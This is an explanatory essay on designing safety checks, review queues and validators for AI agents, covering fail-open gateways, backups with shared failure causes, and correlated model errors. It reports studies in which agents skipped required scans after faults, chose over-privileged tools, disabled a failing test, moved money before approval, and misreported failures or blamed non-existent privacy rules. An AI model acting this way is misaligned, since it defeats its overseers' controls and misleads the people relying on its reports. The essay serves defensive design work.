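A breaker can also stop an agent. In one mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second agent reviews risky actions, and the system ends the run after repeated denials. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) say in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this is meant to make it harder for the agent to game the reviewer.

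### Overload that outlasts its cause

A system can stay overloaded long after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for this. In a passage quoted by Brooker (2021), the paper treats the feedback loop that sustains the overload as the root cause, because many triggers can start the same loop.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that could handle an average of 10 requests a second and received 9.5. Clients waited nine seconds for an answer and retried up to three times. Arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5, but the queue stayed full for the remaining 600 seconds of the simulation.

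Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one takes about nine seconds to reach the front, so its client gives up and sends another copy. The server still processes the old copy, although nobody is waiting for the answer. If every attempt times out, 9.5 new requests a second can become as many as 38 a second. Without retries, the server could process half a request a second more than it receives, which would clear a queue of 100 in about 200 seconds. Alvaro and colleagues got the simulated system to recover quickly by cutting arrivals to 8 a second.

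Changing the order of work can also help. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, modelled a server that could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. A long enough surge left it permanently stuck. Exponential backoff removed the problem. Handling new requests before retries also removed it, without the extra waiting that backoff adds.

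*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 real failures of this kind at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and engineers dropped or throttled requests to recover in over 55% of cases. The sample comes mostly from public incident reports, so it leans towards severe outages and can't show how common these failures are.

A stuck scanner is especially hard to notice if the gateway fails open. The scanner stays busy with reports that have already gone out, while each new report times out and goes out unscanned. An operator who looked at the scanner's processor load would see only that it was busy. The share of uploads that received a verdict before they took effect would reveal the problem.

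### The arithmetic of backups

Suppose the scanner is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If a backup is also down 0.1% of the time and the two fail independently, both are down at once for one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001), or about 32 seconds a year.

Independence is a strong assumption. Let *u* be the share of time that each check is down, and let *β* be the fraction of that downtime with a cause that takes down both. Then:

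$$P(\text{both down}) = \beta u + \big((1-\beta)u\big)^2$$

If *β* is 10%, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. Both checks are then down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year, roughly 100 times as long as if they failed independently. Halving each check's downtime halves this overlap, while cutting *β* from 10% to 1% reduces it about tenfold. Adding a third check barely helps if the shared cause takes it down too, so money is usually better spent on separating two checks than on buying a third.

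AWS divides its data centres into groups, gives each group its own power and network, places the groups a meaningful distance apart, and avoids releasing software to several groups at once. Two validators for agents can fail together even in separate buildings, because they may use the same model provider, account quota, gateway or policy file. They can also both fail on a report that is too long for either of them. Two checks that respond can still make the same mistake, which is a separate problem from failing to respond.

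A backup doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth having in random outages. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of the overreaching actions in its test. If a backup missed 50% and stood in for that reviewer 0.1% of the time, the overall miss rate would rise from 17% to about 17.03%. But anyone who can take down the primary on purpose can have their actions checked by the backup instead, which would miss 50% of the overreaching ones. For actions that could cause large losses, the operator should judge a backup as if it were the only check.

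The formula also assumes that the switch to the backup works. If the switch fails one time in ten, the fraction of time without a check rises by another 1 in 10,000, as much as the shared causes add in the example. The switching code could easily be that unreliable, because it runs only in emergencies.

### Amazon's case against fallback

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never relies on fallback code. Gabrielson uses "fallback" to mean a different method of getting the same result, and "failover" to mean another copy of the same service. A second copy of the scanner would be failover, and a set of fixed rules that replaces a language-model reviewer would be fallback.

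Gabrielson's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had started showing shipping speeds, which came from a supply-chain database. The database couldn't keep up, so engineers put a cache, a store of recent answers, on each web server. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database at once and locked it up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped worldwide because they used the same database.

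Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds. Testing with one failed cache wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the database could cope with one. Gabrielson also points out that if the database could serve the whole site, the cache was unnecessary, and if it couldn't, the fallback was bound to fail when the site needed it most.

The general argument is that emergency code is hard to test because engineers can't easily recreate the conditions in which it runs. Its bugs can stay hidden for years, and by then the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. Emergency code is also usually worse than the normal method in some way, or the company would use it all the time. Google's chapter makes a similar point: "the code path you never use is the code path that (often) doesn't work."

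Gabrielson supports this with one detailed case and Amazon's general experience, and doesn't count how often fallbacks succeed. Amazon's alternatives also suit some checks better than others. Making the main service more reliable is always sensible but never eliminates downtime. Amazon also pushes data out in advance, such as login credentials that stay valid for many hours. This approach, like a browser's list of revoked certificates, doesn't work for a report nobody has scanned yet.

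Failing closed also relies on emergency code. A programmer has to write the branch that blocks the upload when the scanner times out, and that branch may have a bug. It is safer than most fallbacks because it is short and puts no load on another service, but someone still has to test it by turning off the scanner.

If a system can't do without a fallback, AWS recommends running it continuously alongside the main method and using its answers in normal operation. The backup is then a form of failover, and any fault in it shows up in everyday use. Sending every request to both services also keeps the load constant, so an outage doesn't cause a surge. Amazon engineers call this pattern constant work, and All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023) credits it to Colm MacCárthaigh.

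For ordinary data, Gabrielson suggests choosing at random between the two answers. Safety checks need a rule for disagreements. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful reports and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the gateway blocks a report when either check denies it, the pair misses 1% of harmful reports and wrongly blocks about 2% of harmless ones. When one check goes down, the gateway uses the other's verdict, and the miss rate rises to 10% until the first recovers. If the checks tended to miss the same harmful reports, the miss rate with both running would be higher than 1%.

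Running both checks on everything roughly doubles the cost. Sending the backup only 5% of reports costs less and would expose an expired password or a broken parser within hours. It wouldn't have prevented the 2001 outage, though, because the database failed only under full load. The operator also needs to send all traffic to the backup occasionally and confirm that it keeps up.

### The review queue as a service

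A person who reviews actions is also a service with limited capacity, and queueing theory applies in much the same way as it does to a server. Let *λ* be the average number of actions that arrive per hour and *μ* the number that one reviewer can clear. In the simplest model, called M/M/1, actions arrive at random, review times vary randomly around an average, and there is one reviewer. The average time from an action's arrival to a decision is:

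$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

For a reviewer who can clear 60 actions an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 seconds |
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 10 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | Grows without limit |

As reviewers get busier, the average wait increases slowly at first and then very fast, so a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has little spare capacity for a surge in requests. With *c* reviewers, the average wait before a review starts is *P*/(*cμ* − *λ*), where *λ* is the rate at which requests arrive, *μ* is the rate at which each reviewer can handle them, and *P* is the probability that all reviewers are busy. Besanson (2026) uses this formula in *SARC* to argue that a company can't decide which actions need human review without also deciding how many reviewers to employ.

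Uneven review times make the wait longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the review of AI work with a more general queue, in which the wait depends on the spread of review times as well as their average. Suppose 30 actions arrive per hour and the average review takes one minute. In the M/M/1 model, an action waits one minute on average before its review starts. If nine reviews in ten are almost instant and the tenth takes ten minutes, the average review still takes one minute, but the average wait rises to five minutes. Approvals for coding agents may well look like this, with many trivial commands and an occasional long script.

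### An hour without the automatic reviewer

OpenAI has published figures on how much work an automatic reviewer can spare people. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands. Any action outside the sandbox needs approval. In Auto-review mode, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent gives or refuses that approval.

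Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone. OpenAI labels the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings.

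Assume that a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour in these proportions and that one person handles the exceptions at 60 an hour. On a normal day, three actions an hour reach this person, who is busy 5% of the time. Then the automatic reviewer fails for an hour, and the system sends all 720 actions to the person instead. The reviewer clears 60 and 660 pile up. When the automatic reviewer returns, three new actions an hour still arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 57 an hour:

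$$\frac{720 - 60}{60 - 3} = \frac{660}{57} \approx 11.6 \text{ hours}$$

Every minute of outage therefore creates more than 11 minutes of catching up. If the person reviews actions in order of arrival, the last action of the hour waits about 11 hours. Most of that work is also wasted, because the automatic reviewer would have approved about 99% of the actions. The person can expect to see fewer than one of the seven it would have denied during the outage.

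The company would need 13 reviewers to keep up, since 12 could only just match the arrivals and the queue in the model would still grow without limit. A company is unlikely to employ 13 people to do three reviews an hour. The estimate is pessimistic in assuming that agents keep producing new actions while they wait. If there are 40 agents and each stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't exceed 40. This limit doesn't apply if agents move on to other tasks or start helper agents.

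### Keeping the queue short

The operator can reduce the backlog by deciding in advance which actions need human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and reserving people for those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact. If fixed rules could settle 90% of the 720 actions, 72 would reach the reviewer in the outage hour, leaving a backlog of 12 that would take about 13 minutes to clear. Sending people fewer actions may also improve their decisions, as Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found in a simulation of a reviewer who tires.

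Reviewers should start with the actions for which delay does harm. An upload can usually wait, because it can't leak anything while it is held, however sensitive the report is. The half-finished password change from the previous section can't wait, because people stay locked out until somebody approves the next step. The harm that the action itself could do determines whether a person needs to review it and how carefully.

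Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove in a mathematical model that the best risk threshold for sending a case to a person rises as the queue grows and falls as the automated part becomes less reliable. Past a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no threshold keeps both the errors and the queue under control. In their model, though, any case that doesn't go to a person goes ahead automatically. A system that copied this for unscanned uploads would fail open when its reviewers were busiest. The system should instead deny high-loss actions that don't go to a reviewer.

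Each item also needs an expiry time, after which the system denies it. In Besanson's example, purchase orders of 50,000 euros or more go to a manager, and the system denies any order that gets no answer within 600 seconds. If the system approved expired items instead, anyone could get an action through by waiting for a busy hour to submit it. An agent may resubmit an expired request, so the queue needs the same protection against duplicates as the scanner.

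The expiry time sets a sensible maximum length for the queue. A reviewer who clears 60 actions an hour can reach only 10 in ten minutes, so an eleventh would probably expire before its turn. Denying it immediately is better, because the agent can then look for a safer method. With this cap, the reviewer would still clear 60 actions in the outage hour, the system would deny about 650, and the 10 still queued at the end would take roughly ten minutes to clear. Google's chapter also suggests that an overloaded server handle the newest requests first, because the senders of the oldest have probably given up. The same order could suit routine approvals, but not the password change.

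Denying 650 actions blocks a lot of useful work if most were harmless, so the system should also slow the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer, beyond which the system must add delays, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. To keep arrivals at 48 an hour and the average time to a decision at five minutes, the agents in the example would have to slow from 10,000 actions an hour to about 670, which is close to stopping. A milder option is to pause only the actions that need review and let agents continue working inside the sandbox, where 93% of their actions take place.

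When the automatic reviewer comes back, the system should send it the actions that are still waiting. If the reviewer escalated its usual share of the 660 held actions, only about three would need a person, and the catch-up time would fall from 11.6 hours to a few minutes. Sending all 660 at once could overload the reviewer again just as it recovers, so the system should release them gradually and put new requests ahead of old ones.

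## Experiments on agents whose safety check has failed

A fallback chain works only if the harness enforces it. Some systems instead rely on the agent to follow a written procedure. For example, the agent may be instructed to scan a report before uploading it, but nothing blocks the upload if the scan fails. Ma and colleagues tested agents in such systems by making protective services fail and then examining what the agents had done.

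### Faults in the protective step

The study used twelve tasks, four each on changing files, uploading files and querying a database. Each task first required a protective step, such as keeping a copy of the original file, scanning an upload or validating access to the data. The tools were working programs that acted on test files and databases. Seven language models attempted every task three times under each condition. The conditions were no faults, random faults, and faults targeted at the protective service. Of the 756 runs, 747 ended normally.

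The main outcome was protection loss, meaning that a sensitive action took effect without its required check. Ma and colleagues judged this from the changed files, the uploads that arrived and the queries that ran, and ignored the agents' own accounts. The table gives the number of runs in which protection loss followed a fault.

| Kind of task | Random faults | Targeted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Changing files | 1 of 82 | 8 of 84 |
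| Uploading files | 4 of 83 | 15 of 84 |
| Querying a database | 4 of 82 | 18 of 81 |
| All tasks | 9 of 247 (3.6%) | 41 of 249 (16.5%) |

The two columns differ partly because targeted faults affected more runs. The agent still finished the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a company that checked only whether its reports arrived would have missed most of the losses.

Agents also skipped protective steps when nothing was broken, in 84 of 251 healthy runs (33.5%). With targeted faults, protection loss from all causes rose to 49.4%, or about 123 of 249 runs. Of these losses, 41 followed a fault. The other 82 or so made up about a third of the runs, the same share as in the healthy condition. A perfectly reliable scanner would therefore have prevented only a third of the losses in the targeted condition. Preventing the rest would have required making the agents use the scanner.

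The averages combine models with very different results. Targeted faults raised the protection-loss rate by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 targeted runs. GPT-4.1 mini worked without protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs and didn't complete a single task safely, so the fact that it never lost protection after a fault doesn't show that it was safe. Each model had only 36 runs per condition, so the percentages are rough.

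### Longer faults and clearer error messages

In a second study of 1,296 runs, Ma and colleagues gave four of the models the same twelve tasks and varied how many calls to the protective service failed before it recovered. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection in 7 of 36 runs after one failure, 16 after two and 20 after three. Qwen Plus lost protection in 13, 10 and 11 runs. Its losses did not rise with the number of failures because it tended to give up on the check after the first one.

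The runs with one failure are a good reason to have the gateway retry failed calls. The service had already recovered, so one more call would have produced a verdict, but the agents often didn't make it. If the gateway had retried, the agent would never have seen the fault.

Clearer error messages made little difference. Protection loss occurred in 43 of 143 runs when the protective service reported an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown state. Ma and colleagues also gave agents signed evidence of whether the protective step had succeeded, along with a tool to verify the signature. When the state was unknown, this reduced DeepSeek Flash's losses from 6 of 36 runs to none, but GPT-4o mini's went from 12 of 36 to 13 of 34. Across the study, agents took an unprotected action in 68 runs after the tool had returned a valid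 negative result.

Ma and colleagues found that every loss came after the model had received the failure message and produced a new response. This rules out the innocent explanation that the agents had requested the check and the sensitive action together, before they could know that the check had failed. Of the 314 runs with a loss, 284 still finished the task.

### How ARGUS works

ARGUS, Ma and colleagues' defence, lets the agent change its plan after a failure but not the requirements for each sensitive action.

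**Keep the requirements outside the plan.** The operator writes a contract stating that an upload needs a successful scan and a valid authorisation. The contract doesn't name a particular scanner. Before each action, ARGUS works out which requirements are still outstanding:

$$U = \{\,o \in O : o \text{ has no valid evidence in the current state}\,\}$$

*O* is the set of requirements for the proposed action, and *U* is the set of those not yet met. ARGUS allows the action only if *U* is empty. If the agent has authorisation and the scanner then fails, *U* contains only the scan. The agent doesn't have to obtain authorisation again, and it can't remove the scan from *U* by switching to another upload tool.

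A scan result counts as evidence for an action only if it is for the same user, file path, file contents and destination. ARGUS identifies the contents by a digest, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone edits the file, the code changes. Calling the scanner doesn't count as evidence, because the call may have failed.

The agent may propose a different route, such as a second scanner followed by the upload. ARGUS runs the plan step by step on copies of the files, the evidence records and the receiving service, and rejects it if any step lacks something it requires. This catches mistakes in the order of steps, such as editing a file before copying it, which would preserve only the edited version. ARGUS checks database queries against an empty database with the permitted structure, so the trial reads no real records. A plan that passes gets a single-use identifier tied to the contract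 and to the state of the files at that moment.

**ARGUS checks again when the action takes effect.** When the agent submits the identifier, ARGUS compares the current state with the recorded one and repeats the trial. It then checks the outstanding requirements before each real step. Ordinary tool calls go through the same check, so an agent can't avoid it by skipping the plan. If a step fails halfway, ARGUS stops and reports what it has done, but someone else has to undo it.

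The design depends on every sensitive action passing through ARGUS, which is hard to ensure given the 15 paths that Toyoda and colleagues list. The code that tests each requirement must also be correct, and everything relevant must stay the same between the final check and the action.

Ma and colleagues tested the last recheck separately with 448 scripted cases, in which no language model chose the steps. In 224 of these, split evenly between two versions of ARGUS, the authorisation changed or became unavailable after the plan had passed. The version that relied on the authorisation from the start of the session let all 112 of its final actions through, while the version that rechecked with the host blocked all 112. The authorisation service was unavailable in 16 of those blocked cases, so the second version failed closed. It still completed all 16 legitimate recoveries in which the authorisation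 remained valid.

### Blocking with and without guidance

The main test of ARGUS compared three set-ups. In the first, nothing enforced the requirements. In the second, a gate blocked unprotected actions and returned a generic refusal. The third had the same gate but also told the agent which requirement was missing and how to meet it. All three gave agents the same tools, including other ways to obtain the protection. In each set-up, four models did the twelve tasks three times with healthy services and three times with a protective service whose first three calls failed, for a total of 864 runs.

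Ma and colleagues found 97 protection losses, all in runs without enforcement. The 576 runs with a gate had none. This mostly confirms that the gate worked as written, because a correct gate on every path can't let an unprotected action through. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the result doesn't prove the gate would be complete in production.

The number of tasks agents finished is more informative because the design doesn't guarantee it. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash finished 28 of 36 with blocking alone and 35 of 35 with guidance. After matching runs of the same task, Ma and colleagues estimated the improvement at 22.2 percentage points for DeepSeek Flash (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 36.1) and 30.6 points for GPT-4o mini. The interval for GPT-4o mini reached zero,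 so chance could explain its improvement.

DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed the guidance. Without enforcement, it finished all 36 tasks during the faults, but only 19 with protection. With blocking alone, it finished nearly all of them safely. The model could evidently find a safe route but often didn't take it until the gate blocked the unsafe one. Qwen Plus finished 30 tasks without enforcement, but only 7 with protection. It improved less with guidance than GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek Flash did.

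In one database task, the agent without enforcement continued after an incomplete access check, and the agent with a plain block left the task unfinished. The agent with guidance used an equivalent check and a restricted view of the data, and completed the query safely.

The trial on copies, the most elaborate part of ARGUS, probably contributed little to these gains, because ARGUS accepted only 23 plans in the experiment and agents carried out 21 of them. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the gate and its more useful refusals. A company could therefore start with a gateway that returns "scan missing, second scanner available" and add plan validation later, although nobody has tested that simpler version.

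### Evidence from newer models

The main weakness of these experiments is the choice of models. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, and several of the others are small or cheap. The sample includes no models from Anthropic or Google, and no OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards. The experiments also used artificial faults and local services, so the results can't show how often protection loss happens in a real company. There seems to be no exact replication on the strongest models of late 2026, but several studies have tested related behaviour on newer models.

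Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave agents 544 tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three that had more power than the task needed, and any of the six could do the job. An agent asked to change an employee's manager, for example, could use the normal HR form or write directly to the database and bypass validation. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error. Yang and colleagues counted the runs in which an agent used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

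Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 still turned to a powerful tool more often as ordinary tools failed, in 5 tasks before any failure, 13 after one and 35 after two. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but raised its unnecessary use of powerful tools from 50.4% to 60.7%.

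Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 tasks on eight models. They also ran three local models on a version without errors to isolate the effect of failure. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks when everything worked, and did so prematurely in 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed first. The figures for Qwen3-30B were 6.1% and 63.4%. Llama 3.1 8B showed no effect. Its rate was only 12.9%, compared with 55.9% in the original study, so details such as tool order or how a provider runs the model may matter a lot.

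Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated early in only 1.5% of tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but the model finished only 19.9% of the tasks, even though a second call to any of those tools would have worked. Telling agents to prefer low privileges and labelling each tool with its privilege level helped several other models. The share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B finished without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, although it still used one in 39.3% of tasks. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but can't replace it.

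These tests concern broken tools in general, and only some of the powerful tools bypassed a safety check. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also studied general faults in *Knowing When to Stop*. They gave eight models programming tasks in a damaged environment, for example with a source folder the agent had no permission to change. When only outside help could fix the problem, agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, but still used up their whole budget of steps in about a third. One agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to gain administrator access and disabled a failing test.

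When agents had a tool for asking a person to take over, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests, such as attempts to read protected credentials, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool and hardly improved. These results suggest that agents need both a gate and an approved way to stop, though the operator can't count on every model to stop that way.

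*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Tool failure was only one of eight reasons for holding back, so this score is weak evidence about how agents behave when a safety check fails. The paper also found that the ability to finish tasks was largely independent of the ability to recognize when not to act.

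Individual runs with recent models come closer to showing a failed check. In one run from *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared workplaces, GPT-6 Astra tried to read a helper program before running it. The read failed with a decoding error, and the agent immediately ran the program. In another run, Claude Opus 5 asked to inspect a file in detail and to execute it in the same message, so the inspection result came too late to stop the execution. A harness can prevent this by holding the execution request until the inspection has returned.

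In one run of *Bank-World* (2026), a simulation of banking work, an agent running a Gemini model transferred money before the transfer was approved. A manager had approved a transfer of 43,650 dollars, but the agent then found evidence for a larger one. It requested approval for 51,800 dollars, read that the request was still pending, and made the transfer 85 seconds later. The manager approved it about three minutes after the transfer. In another attempt at the same task, a Gemini agent waited for approval and got full marks. These cases show that newer models still sometimes act without a verdict, but not how often they do.

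### Agents that misreport a technical failure

A person can repair a broken check or take over a decision only if somebody reports the fault accurately. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested whether agents do this, using simulated business tools that failed silently. Each reply had the success code 200 but contained an empty list, an empty field, an unfamiliar error code or a nearly empty record. Four models received 30 routine requests, such as looking up an account balance. In 56.6% of 396 usable runs, the agent presented the failure as a real finding, for example that an account had no transactions.

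That figure probably overstates how much the agents invented, because a healthy database also returns an empty list when it has no matching records. An agent that received one couldn't know anything was wrong. The difference between the categories is also small, since Singh counts "there is no profile data available" as an invention and "I was unable to retrieve the profile" as honest. The results with unfamiliar error codes are stronger evidence, because the codes gave the agent a visible reason for doubt.

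Agents sometimes blamed a safety rule that didn't exist. They did this once in 396 runs with a neutral prompt, and in 15 of 380 runs (3.95%) when Singh added instructions to prioritise privacy and data security. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records. An operator who reads that a record is unavailable "due to privacy restrictions" has no reason to look for a broken tool. Fifteen cases are too few to give a precise rate, and the models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models) were all old by late 2026.

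Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found that the rate of false reports depended most on the form of the failure. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 requests that the tool should have been able to answer, and made every tool call return something unusable. When the reply was marked as an error, the model never gave a false report under the study's main prompt. When the reply was marked as successful but the value was redacted, it gave a false report in 45.3% of cases. The average rate across all types of failure was 14.1%.

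This seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that clear error messages didn't prevent protection loss, but the two studies measured different things. An agent can truthfully report that the scan failed and still upload the file. Marking failures clearly improves the agent's report, but a gate is still needed to block the upload.

Sethi and colleagues reduced false reports from 14.1% to 0.87% by requiring the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined had instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed. With the prompts from three of those frameworks, the status line also reduced false reports, but only to between 3.6% and 6.1%. Software can read the line and alert an operator, but the line shouldn't serve as permission to act, because it is the agent's own account of what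 happened.

Agents handle incomplete data worse than missing data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into 2,100 runs in which four models used working files, databases and a local web server. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3% of all runs, but in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned only part of the data. One agent received half the rows and so reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When agents were simply denied access, they usually reported the problem.

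Agents rarely notice such gaps on their own. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on production services, where a search could return nothing because the agent had used a term the service didn't recognise. In the 94 runs that ended with no results, the agent tried another term in 11 and never found the right one. Most answers included some caution, but in 28% of the silent failures the agent falsely stated, without qualification, that nothing existed.

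For a scanner, "no results" means the report is clean, so a silent fault is treated as permission to upload. The gateway should therefore read the scanner's reply itself and convert anything empty or malformed into an explicit error before the agent sees it. Sethi and colleagues suggest this kind of conversion for tools in general but haven't tested it.

A second model that watches for errors helps less when tool results are partial. Kaynar and colleagues added one that compared the agent's answers with the tool outputs, and wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. With partial data, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the monitor started after a visible error and most of those runs had none. A scanner could expose missing data by returning the number of bytes it had read, which the gateway could compare with the file's size.

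## Experiments on whether backup checkers make the same mistakes

A gateway can hold an upload until a validator approves it, but the approval may be wrong. An earlier example assumed that two checks made independent mistakes, so although each missed 10% of harmful reports, together they missed only 1%. Engineers once assumed the same about redundant software, and a well-known 1980s experiment tested that assumption.

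### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked their outputs against those of a trusted reference program.

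Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Having the same teachers doesn't explain this, because programs written in different states also failed together. One from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times. They would have failed together about twice by chance, but did so 325 times.

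Programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail with limited precision. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the experiment had tested casual classroom work, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study, in which only one pair among 82 faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that different faults can make programs fail on the same inputs, and that the study hadn't tested for this. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also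 rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. That seems to settle the question of independence, although Cai, Vouk and Lyu, another of the original critics, still called the matter "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005).

Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs make similar errors. Programs with many possible outputs can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement at least reveals a problem. Validators that can only allow or deny lack this protection, because two that wrongly allow a report give the same answer.

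In Knight and Leveson's experiment, majority voting helped a lot, but far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. According to their reply, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40. Given the individual failure rates, independence would have reduced this to about one. The experiment covered one small program, and nobody was choosing inputs to defeat it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates the most critical systems need.

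In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs in a million, against about 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Majority voting among three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131, but most of that gain seems to have come from outvoting one very poor program that accounted for more than half of all failures.

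### Errors that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected by chance when there are three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that had more options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

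When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points, more than twice the effect of sharing a company. Buying a backup from another vendor may therefore remove only a small part of the overlap. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two validators would both miss a harmful action.

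Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all questions and removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

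In another experiment, nine models marked the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for real accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). An automatic reviewer may likewise be too lenient with an agent that runs on a similar model. The backup should therefore differ from the agent as well as from the primary validator.

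Those models are old by late 2026, but somewhat newer ones show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel got 72.0% right, and its best member got 71.8%. These questions are unusually ambiguous, since the "right" answer is whatever most of 100 people chose. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

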